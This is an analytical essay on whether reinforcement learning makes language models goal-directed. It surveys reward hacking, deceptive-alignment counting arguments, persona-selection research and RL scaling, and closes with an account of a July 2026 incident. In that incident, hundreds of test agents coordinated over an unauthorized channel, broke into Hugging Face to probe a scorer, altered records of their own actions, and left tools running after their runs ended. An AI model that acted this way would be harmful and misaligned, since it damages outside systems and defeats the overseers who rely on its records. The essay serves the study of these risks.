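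Critics replied that some RL methods do produce something close to a reward maximizer. AlphaZero learns to estimate how good each position is and searches for the moves with the best prospects. Bostrom's 2014 discussion of RL described methods that gradually build up this kind of evaluation, so Turner's argument doesn't refute what he said about those methods. But developers tune language models with policy-gradient methods, whose basic form dates from 1992, and Turner's description fits these better than Bostrom's does. A researcher who had trained at Berkeley objected that people there already understood the update as Turner did. He attributed the confusion to habit, because theorists studied perfectly optimal agents, which are easier to reason about, and then forgot that trained agents aren't optimal.

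A more serious reply concerns systems that understand their own training. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra imagined a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback across a wide range of tasks. The model comes to understand how the company rewards it, and sometimes it could raise its reward by manipulating the process. Even if it tries this only once, as an experiment, it gets more reward, and the next update strengthens whatever led to the attempt. Turner's own equation gives this result, because the thinking that reward reinforces can include thoughts about reward.

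Variety in training makes reward-focused thinking more likely. If a model trains on a thousand kinds of task, reward on every one of them can strengthen the habit of working out what the grader checks, while only the tasks that involve code strengthen the habit of closing brackets. Turner had acknowledged that many different tasks might reinforce reward-focused thinking, but he answered that the same training selects equally hard for systems that just do the tasks. He expected advanced RL agents to care about reward a little, as many people do, without making it their main aim.

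Turner also argued that a reflective agent would avoid the button, because pressing it would change what the agent cares about and so defeat its current aims. Omohundro used the same reasoning about the chess robot that protects its utility function, and Turner said that his argument relied on instrumental convergence. In a footnote, he quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, whose conversations with him had led to the essay. Pope expected that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change its values. So even if Turner is right that reward won't be the goal, an agent with some other lasting goal might still take control of its own training.

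As language models began to cheat on coding tasks, readers asked Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, whether the models had proved him wrong. He answered that the cheating was a different phenomenon. The models find unintended ways to complete the task, such as writing the expected answers into the program, whereas his essay was about systems that seek reward for its own sake. He is right that a model can game a unit test without caring about reward, as the claw that only appeared to grasp the ball shows. But his claim now rules out little that a user would notice. Someone whose program contains faked results is no better off if the model wanted the tests to pass rather than the reward for passing them.

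### Counting possible minds

Pope went on to attack other parts of the older argument with Nora Belrose, a researcher at the research group EleutherAI. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (November 2023), they argued that developers have far more influence over a network than parents have over a child, because training can adjust every parameter directly. In February 2024 they turned to the fear that a model might behave well in training only as a pretence. Joe Carlsmith had examined the main argument for this fear a few months earlier. It runs roughly as follows:

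1. A model with almost any ambitious long-term goal has a reason to behave well during training, so that it can pursue the goal later.
2. Only a narrow range of goals would lead a model to behave well because it wants what its developers want.
3. So if training selects only for good behaviour, it will probably find a pretender, because there are so many more kinds.

Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned to label every photograph in its training set as cat or dog, and must now label ten new ones. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label the ten, and only one gets them all right. If training picked at random among the networks that fit the old photographs, a perfect score on the new ones would happen about one time in a thousand. But well-trained networks do this regularly, because training strongly favours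 some solutions over others. The number of possible pretenders therefore shows very little without knowing which solutions training favours.

This is a good objection to counting, but it leaves the original question open. Networks generalize well from photographs of cats because the simplest rule that fits the old photographs usually fits the new ones. That doesn't settle whether the simplest motive that fits good behaviour in training is an honest one, and *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* was about the failure of one argument. The ability to adjust every parameter also helps only as far as the developers can tell good behaviour from bad. If their raters approve of accounts that merely look correct, the developers will use that ability to train the network more efficiently to produce such accounts.

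Turner read a draft of their essay and wrote his own memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which he posted in March 2024. He thought the field of alignment was partly founded on confused ideas, and he worried that activists were taking those ideas to lawmakers in Washington. He said there was no good evidence that future language models would become an existential threat by themselves, "even without being prompted towards a large-scale task." He did worry that people would turn models into agents and then give them very large projects.

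Several commenters thought this conceded most of what mattered, since people can turn a capable model into an agent as easily as they could Bengio's predictor. One expected people to build in agency deliberately, whether or not RL would have produced it by accident. A defender of Turner's position complained that anyone can use "future algorithms will be different and more dangerous" as an excuse not to learn from present systems. He added that the core methods of RL had changed little in thirty years. Both sides have a point, but the defender's complaint doesn't answer the commenters' argument, which requires no new algorithms, only better models and customers who want work done.

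### Stories about AI as training data

In 2025 and 2026 these writers turned from criticizing the older arguments to asking which characters a language model learns, and from what. Turner argued in March 2025 that text about dangerous AI might help to produce it. A model reads many stories, forum posts and research papers in which AI systems deceive people and seize power, and developers later train it to speak as an AI. If it predicts how an AI would behave, it draws partly on those texts. Turner called the result self-fulfilling misalignment and suggested filtering such text from the training data or adding better examples. A year earlier he had dismissed many of the old arguments as confused, and now he was warning that they might do harm when models were trained on them.

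The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had written about language models since GPT-2, made a related case in the June 2025 essay *the void*. In 2021, Anthropic researchers turned a pretrained model into a rudimentary assistant by giving it fourteen sample conversations with a helpful AI and having it continue in that style. No such AI existed, so the model had almost nothing to draw on except those conversations and science fiction. In nostalgebraist's view, the assistant character has lacked substance from the beginning, and later models have filled it in with whatever people write about chatbots, including researchers' alarming reports of tests in which they placed a model in a melodramatic story and it responded in character.

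*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026) is the most careful statement of this view. All three authors work at Anthropic. They did not claim the idea was original, and they named Janus, Shanahan and nostalgebraist among those who had said similar things. They proposed that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant's traits largely explain how the product behaves.

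Their best evidence is a surprising side effect of training. A model trained to write insecure code for ordinary programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. On the persona account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose the model initially assigns a 95% probability to the Assistant being conscientious and 5% to it being malicious. A conscientious programmer slips a security hole into the code, say, 2% of the time, and a malicious one 60%. After one insecure example, the products are 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 and 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so the malicious character's share rises to about 61%. If the user had asked for insecure code, as a teacher might, a conscientious programmer would supply it perhaps 90% of the time and a malicious one 95%, and the malicious character's share would rise only to 5.3%. In the experiments,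 models trained on the same code after explicit requests for it did not become broadly malicious.

Marks and colleagues also report that when researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips." Nothing in its later training would plausibly have taught it that goal, which is Bostrom's example and a stock joke about dangerous AI. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the completion isn't evidence that the model had one, but it does show that the model draws on familiar ideas about dangerous AI when it has to guess what such an AI would want. Tice and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, tested Turner's hypothesis more directly. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text produced a worse-behaved assistant, while adding descriptions of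 well-behaved AI produced a better-behaved one.

Other findings count against the simplest form of the simulator account. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a program to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the pretrained model behind it gave the two outcomes about equal chances in most versions of the test. If the model were only predicting text, the Assistant's preferences should not affect how the coin lands. One explanation is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, and another is that the network itself has acquired preferences. The researchers say their evidence can't settle which is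 right, but they reject the view that later training only updates the model's beliefs about who is speaking, calling it somewhat too strong.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2016 paper with the office-cleaning robot, brought this account into a much more public argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he rejected the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. He thought it rested on the hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers had instead found that models inherit many humanlike motives from pretraining, and that later training selects among them more than it installs a new goal. He added that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often a tidy story about them turns out to be wrong.

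Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, though a commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about his essay, defended him. The accusation is partly fair. Amodei's criticism applies to Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's paperclip factory, which each have a single goal. It applies much less to Ngo and colleagues, who had already replaced the single goal with several that a network learns in training, or to Carlsmith, whose argument requires only systems that plan.

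Amodei kept what he called a more moderate version of the worry, in which models behave strangely for many reasons and some of that behaviour will be persistent, focused and destructive. A model might pick up rebellion from science fiction. It might take an ethical argument to an extreme and decide that people deserve to die for eating animals. It might seek power because it is playing a power-hungry character, rather than to achieve some other goal. He described an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments where researchers told Claude not to cheat but left cheating possible. After it cheated, it became destructive in other ways, as though it had concluded from the cheating that it was a bad character. The researchers solved this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would help them find flaws in the environments, which is the same remedy as asking for the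 insecure code.

This position is easier to defend than a prediction of certain doom but harder to test. Amodei says the risk is real but gives no probability, and almost any misbehaviour would fit a theory that many strange things can go wrong. His one testable claim is that training Claude to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution is a feasible goal for 2026. The constitution describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. Repeated, serious departures from it would show that selecting a character is less reliable than he hoped.

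### Forecasts for long tasks and heavy RL

From late 2024, developers trained models with far more RL and gave them tools and longer tasks, which made the models less like the systems these accounts first described. In 2022 Janus had asked how RLHF and similar methods would change a simulator, and left the question open. But Janus also wrote that instrumental goals come into play when training judges actions by their consequences, which pretraining doesn't do. Long-horizon RL does judge actions this way, so if Janus's explanation of why GPT-3 didn't seek power is right, it should apply less as models get more of this training.

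Turner's update rule supports the same view. If a coding agent takes 200 steps and the program passes its tests, a simple policy-gradient method makes all 200 actions more likely, including a quick look at how the tests work. Over many tasks the useful habits accumulate, and some of them, such as persisting and working around obstacles, are useful for nearly any goal. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* asked about training powerful models for an extremely long time on the outcomes of varied tasks, until they pursue outcomes in a wide range of circumstances. Someone, apparently Turner, replied that this "could be a very bad idea" because training for agency may well produce agency, possibly of broad scope, and that such training was more dangerous than pretraining but would not obviously lead to disaster by default.

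This is the camp's clearest concession, though Turner would not call it a reversal, since his memo was about language models that nobody had directed at a large project. His reassurance therefore depended on what developers did next. Another participant in the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* expected imitation to remain the most efficient way to gain new abilities until AI was very close to human level, and so expected little need for RL before then. Developers have since relied on RL much more than that forecast implied, although pretraining still supplies most of what their models know.

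Marks and colleagues acknowledged that RL can create agents that don't imitate a human character, since networks that learned chess and Go from scratch became superhuman. They nevertheless expected training to keep reusing characters for as long as the work resembles what a capable person might do, because the models can already simulate people. They thought the account was most likely to fail if developers trained models on very unfamiliar work, such as reading genomic data directly or running hundreds of factories at once. They had no sense that the account became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased the later stages of training, though this was an impression rather than a measurement, and they work for the company that makes the models. They also found it plausible that the account could become much less useful in future.

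They described one way this might happen without anyone noticing. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, so neither character deceives anyone, but the user is still misled. A researcher who examined only the characters' intentions would find nothing wrong. Similarly, RL could train a network to switch between characters in whatever way keeps users talking longest, even though no character wants that.

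Amodei expected models to become more coherent over long periods as they grow more capable, because long tasks require it. Soares had said much the same in 2023, but the two differ over what will persist. Yudkowsky and Soares expect odd drives that happened to overlap with what developers wanted during training, whereas Marks and colleagues expect any model that turns dangerous to have familiar motives, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They also expect researchers can find those motives inside the network, because it will represent them much as it represents the same traits in people described in its training data.

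Researchers can test this disagreement by studying how heavily trained models misbehave. If changing a model's character description or training text corrects the misbehavior, the persona account gains support. If the model keeps pursuing an aim that resembles nothing in human writing, whatever character its developers give it, Yudkowsky and Soares will have the better explanation.

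## Whether reinforcement learning and longer tasks are making models more goal-directed

Both ways of forecasting predict that training on long tasks will make models more persistent. They disagree about what the persistence will serve.

Goal-based forecasters such as Soares expect RL to produce some aims that nobody intended and that persist when the prompt or setting changes. On the persona account, RL mostly refines a character that could already plan, so misbehaviour should occur mainly in situations that resemble the training and should change when developers change the training examples or the character.

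An agent that tries forty ways around a broken test fits both forecasts. Telling them apart requires checking whether the agent keeps the same goal when the task changes. Models might also become erratic on long tasks and fail in ways that serve no goal.

### RL's share of the computing power

OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Other companies soon adopted the kind of RL used to train o1 and extended it to agents that write code and use tools.

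Few developers have said how much computing power they use for reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek said it spent $294,000 turning its base model into R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. That is roughly 5% of the $5.6 million or so it reported for the base model's final training run. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 that July showed RL using about as much computing power as pretraining. Cursor, which makes a code editor, disclosed that RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 used more computing power than pretraining the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

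Digital Applied concludes that the leading laboratories generally now spend more on later training than on pretraining. That may be true, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the split. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say the laboratories are intent on scaling up RL and credit it with the major recent gains in ability. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, a contractor that helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, now works mostly on RL. That is evidence about what people are working on, which can shift much faster than computing power does. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says the data on RL scaling are thin and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

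RL's share of training also depends on whether one counts calculations or money. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assumes in its cost estimates that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, because RL requires the model to generate a great deal of text. At the midpoints, 25% and 12.5%, a calculation costs twice as much in RL, so a developer that devoted a third of its training calculations to RL would spend half its training budget on it.

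Christiano had expected RL to use the large majority of the computing power, and in 2023 he was plainly wrong. By late 2026 his forecast looks much more plausible, though nobody has shown that it is true. If "large majority" means 80% of the cost, RL would need twice as many calculations as pretraining by Epoch AI's midpoint estimates, and no leading laboratory has reported such a ratio. His picture of a system like AlphaZero still differs from practice in an important way, because developers apply RL to a model already pretrained on text. Events since 2024 have given more support to his fears about RL over longer horizons.

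### The case for learning from experience

In 2025, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook with the can-collecting robot, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers should go much further. They wrote that useful human data was running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that a system that only imitates people can't discover what people don't know. Their main example was AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs from human mathematicians, and RL then generated about a hundred million more.

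They wanted agents that learn continuously over months or years, from rewards measured in the world instead of a rater's opinion of an answer. A health agent, for example, might track a user's sleep, heart rate and exercise through wearable devices and adjust its advice based on what helped. Its reward would depend on the user's health, and it could try an approach that no doctor had suggested.

Silver and Sutton accepted that such agents would give people fewer chances to step in and might think in ways that are harder to interpret. But they also expected some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that people were unhappy with what it was doing, and developers could let its reward function change in response. In their example, the reward of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer could change before the agent used up the Earth.

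A goal-based forecaster would reply that this works only if the agent lets people change its reward, which instrumental convergence gives it a reason to prevent. Silver and Sutton's proposal is therefore a much better test of the older argument than any chatbot. Developers have so far adopted only part of the proposal, since most of the RL they have described uses tasks that end and that a computer can grade.

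### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing work that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

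In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Two months later, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

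By Soares's definition, a system "wants" whatever it steers towards around obstacles, so this growth is already growth in wanting. But METR's testers choose the target each time. A model that abandoned every aim at the end of the conversation could still have a time horizon of a month, so the time horizon is very little evidence about the lasting, unintended aims that MIRI worries about. It also doesn't measure what a model does when a task can't be done.

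### How hard models try

The blocks-world experiments by Everitt and colleagues in spring 2025 measured effort separately from ability, and most models did not use their full ability. In one test of persistence, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed once it reached a certain height, and the model could then give up or start again. In another, the program replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

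Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, and mostly the same models rebuilt the fallen tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouraged model still fell well short of what its abilities allowed. This suggests that trying hard is partly a trait of the model, which we wouldn't expect if the prompt alone determined its behavior. A data-based forecaster can still explain it as a general habit, learned in training, of being thorough or finishing quickly.

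The researchers didn't compare a model before and after heavy RL, which is the main weakness for the present question. A low score is also ambiguous. A model that stacks blocks carelessly may be trying to keep its answers short because its developers rewarded that, which would be a sign of another aim rather than a lack of one.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, came closer to measuring the effect of RL. They studied OpenAI models that had been given about as much RL as a leading model but had not yet had safety training. These models became more likely to follow what they took to be the grader's preference, even when the user or developer wanted something else. This is some evidence against Turner's view that reward would not become the main target, and it fits Cotra's reply. The study doesn't show how much of the tendency remains after safety training.

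### Whether mistakes have a direction

If a model has a stable aim that its makers didn't intend, its failures should tend to go the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models many times on the same tasks and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its results vary but are right on average.

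On coding tasks, the researchers scored each unit test as 1 if the model's program passed and 0 if it failed, and measured error as the average squared gap from a perfect score. If there are four tests and a model always fails the last one, its error is 0.25, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that fails one test at random each time has the same error, but its average score on every test is 0.75. Its squared bias is 0.25², or 0.0625, and variance makes up the other 0.1875, so its error-incoherence is 0.1875/0.25, or 0.75.

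The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They attempted most questions at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about how an AI should behave. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from scatter across attempts. Hard questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers split attempts at the same question into longer and shorter halves, the longer half was much less coherent, although about equally accurate.

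Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

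Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. They also argue from theory that optimizers of any fixed objective are a vanishingly small part of all the systems a network could be. This counting argument has the weakness that Belrose and Pope found in the counting argument for deceptive models. The number of possible systems that don't optimize matters little if training favours the few that do, and RL on the results of long tasks pushes in that direction.

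The measurements are better evidence than the theory, but they come from tasks whose scoring was sound. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink. This is the case that worries goal-based forecasters. The method can also miss this bias, because a model that reliably fooled the tests on a coding task would have no error by this measure. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that ordinary mistakes conceal a hidden aim, but much weaker reason to doubt that models will exploit a faulty score.

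### Are language agents a safer kind of agent?

In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language models had made it possible to build much safer agents than those trained by reinforcement learning. Their proposed "language agents" store beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences and call on a language model to update them and choose the next action. In a 2023 experiment, researchers filled a simulated town with such agents. One of them, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of the day the whole town was discussing his chances.

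Their argument was roughly this:

1. RL agents go wrong because a reward function leaves something out, or because the agent learns a goal that merely accompanied reward in training.
2. A language agent takes its goal from a sentence, which the model interprets with common sense.
3. People can read the agent's goals and plans, so they can catch a dangerous one and shut it down.
4. So language agents are much less likely than RL agents to seek power, and much easier to stop if they do.

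Researchers once tried to teach a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for raising the bottom of the red brick. The robot flipped the red brick over. A language agent asked to stack the bricks would know that flipping one doesn't count. Unlike the agent in the first section, an agent that understood that keys are for opening boxes would stop collecting them once it had enough.

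Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied this to Carlsmith's estimate. Given that someone builds AGI, his figures imply a chance of catastrophe of about 10%. They suggested cutting two of his steps tenfold and halving another:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

With smaller cuts of 50% and 25%, the result was 1.9%. Most of the reduction depends on the assumption that developers will build agents by writing instructions rather than by training them with reward. The two philosophers wrote that if language agents performed worse than RL agents, investment would shift to RL, and they hoped developers would use RL only in modules for narrow skills.

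Developers instead applied RL to the language model itself, on the same long tasks it would do as an agent. The sentence in the prompt became one of several influences on what the agent pursues. GPT-5 was instructed to put the specification ahead of the tests, but it still cheated on most of the altered repair tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. Step 2 therefore no longer holds as they stated it. Step 3 holds up somewhat better, because models still do much of their planning in words that people can read.

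Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubted that these systems were agents in the ordinary sense. They held that we can credit something with goals only if we can pick it out from its surroundings, recognize it again later, and find it reasonably consistent. A language model keeps no record between calls, may answer the same question differently each time, and can change course after a small change in wording. Adding a memory file helps, but the continuity then depends on whoever edits the file. If someone shortens a purchasing agent's history and drops the line about its budget, what is nominally the same agent may spend without limit.

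This is a fair objection to the view that a model's goals must persist as a person's do. But it is less reassuring about danger, because an aim can persist in text that many short-lived copies of a model read and act on.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

That happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, the AI platform. OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

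METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account, written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorized way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

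The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to find an answer key, as early commentators assumed. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack. Their written reasoning also shows that they recognized that the attack was outside their task.

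Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* gives the goal-based reading, calling the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at a task in ways its makers didn't intend. It compares the AI to the paperclip maximizer, which also does only what someone told it to do. It argues that early chatbots were only temporarily harmless, and that training on coding, hacking and games then gave models goals at several levels: to succeed at the present task, to repeat actions that had led to success before, and to gain abilities that help with success in general. The essay appeared before METR's report and accepts the answer-key theory, but the real motive fits its argument at least as well.

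Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she too had expected to find the agents looking for answer keys. She thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover, because of its scale and the agents' cooperation and ambition. This is her personal opinion, and it assumes that a takeover would differ from such incidents only in degree.

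A forecaster working from data would start with what developers had trained models to do. *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026) argues that the channel the agents found was surprising but their coordination was not, since laboratories had worked hard to make models divide up work and follow instructions from other agents. OpenAI's own findings are consistent with this. Reece (2026) quotes its statement that the agents "rarely 'gave up'", even when a task looked impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

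The main model's history matters too. OpenAI said in a conference talk that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, suspects that training is the key to what went wrong. If agents that shared tricks earned more reward, RL would have strengthened the sharing, and the attack would be a habit carried into a new setting. METR didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, so this remains a plausible guess.

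Neither side can easily explain the agents' cooperation. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing so that others could learn something, and some left tools running that would report back after their own run had ended. A system that maximized only its own score would not do this. But many of these agents had impossible tasks or thought the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. Their messages also resemble those of a human team under pressure, with appeals to honour commitments and complaints about duplicated work, as the persona account would predict.

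The incident also can't show whether the agents were reward optimizers in Turner's sense, because the agents with impossible tasks never had to choose between doing the task and getting the reward.

The incident counts against the idea that failures on long tasks will be mainly erratic. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, although at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. In the terms of Hägele and colleagues, this failure was nearly all bias, meaning the agents erred in the same direction. Their attempts weren't independent, because they were reading one another's messages. But sharing messages may be how scatter disappears in practice, since hundreds of agents can use what one of them discovers by luck.

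There is little sign that the agents had a longer plan. They tried to alter the records of their own actions, but the investigators saw them do so only to fool the scorer. The agents seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning. However, the investigators relied on AI tools to read a huge amount of material, looked almost entirely at one week, and didn't test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

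### An experiment that could decide

Longer time horizons, persistence and new workarounds fit both forecasts. The evidence that separates them is mixed. Cheating falls steeply when a prompt tells models to stop and point out flawed tests, and the July agents directed their deception at a scorer, which RL had taught models to satisfy. Both findings favour the data-based forecaster. But nearly all the agents took part in the attack, and heavily trained models tend to side with the grader against the user, which is closer to what a goal-based forecaster expected. On balance, RL seems to be making models more goal-directed, and training plainly encouraged the aims that have appeared so far. Nobody has yet shown an aim that is unrelated to training and lasts from one task to the next.

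A company could test this by training several copies of one pretrained model that differ only in their RL. One copy would receive no RL, another would receive RL only on short tasks, and the rest would receive increasing amounts on long tasks. Half of the long-task copies would be trained with scorers that an agent can fool, and half with scorers that people had checked carefully. Researchers would then give every copy the same impossible jobs in settings unlike the training, varying the character description and sometimes removing the scorer.

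| Condition | Goal-based forecast | Data-based forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More long-task RL, sound scorers | Unintended aims still appear and grow stronger | Few appear, because cheating never paid |
| No scorer in the test | The model still pursues some end that nobody set | The model reports the problem or stops early |
| New character description | The aim survives | The aim changes with the character |
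| Many separate attempts | Failures go the same way in every setting | Failures depend on the setting and wording |

The agents in the last test must not be able to communicate, or an idea that spread from one agent could look like a shared aim. The researchers would also have to define bias by the end state that a model keeps producing, not by how far its answers are from the right one, so that successful cheating would count as bias. A result in favour of the data-based forecaster would not be conclusive, because a model that recognized the test might behave well for that reason, and Soares could say that its odd drives had not yet had a chance to affect its behaviour. The opposite result would be harder to dismiss, and if copies trained only with sound scorers developed the same unrequested aim and kept it under every character, it would seriously undermine the persona account.

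Academic researchers can run small experiments on open models, but those models may be too weak at long tasks to show the effect. Only the developers have access to the training runs of the largest models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to find out whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular RL runs, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
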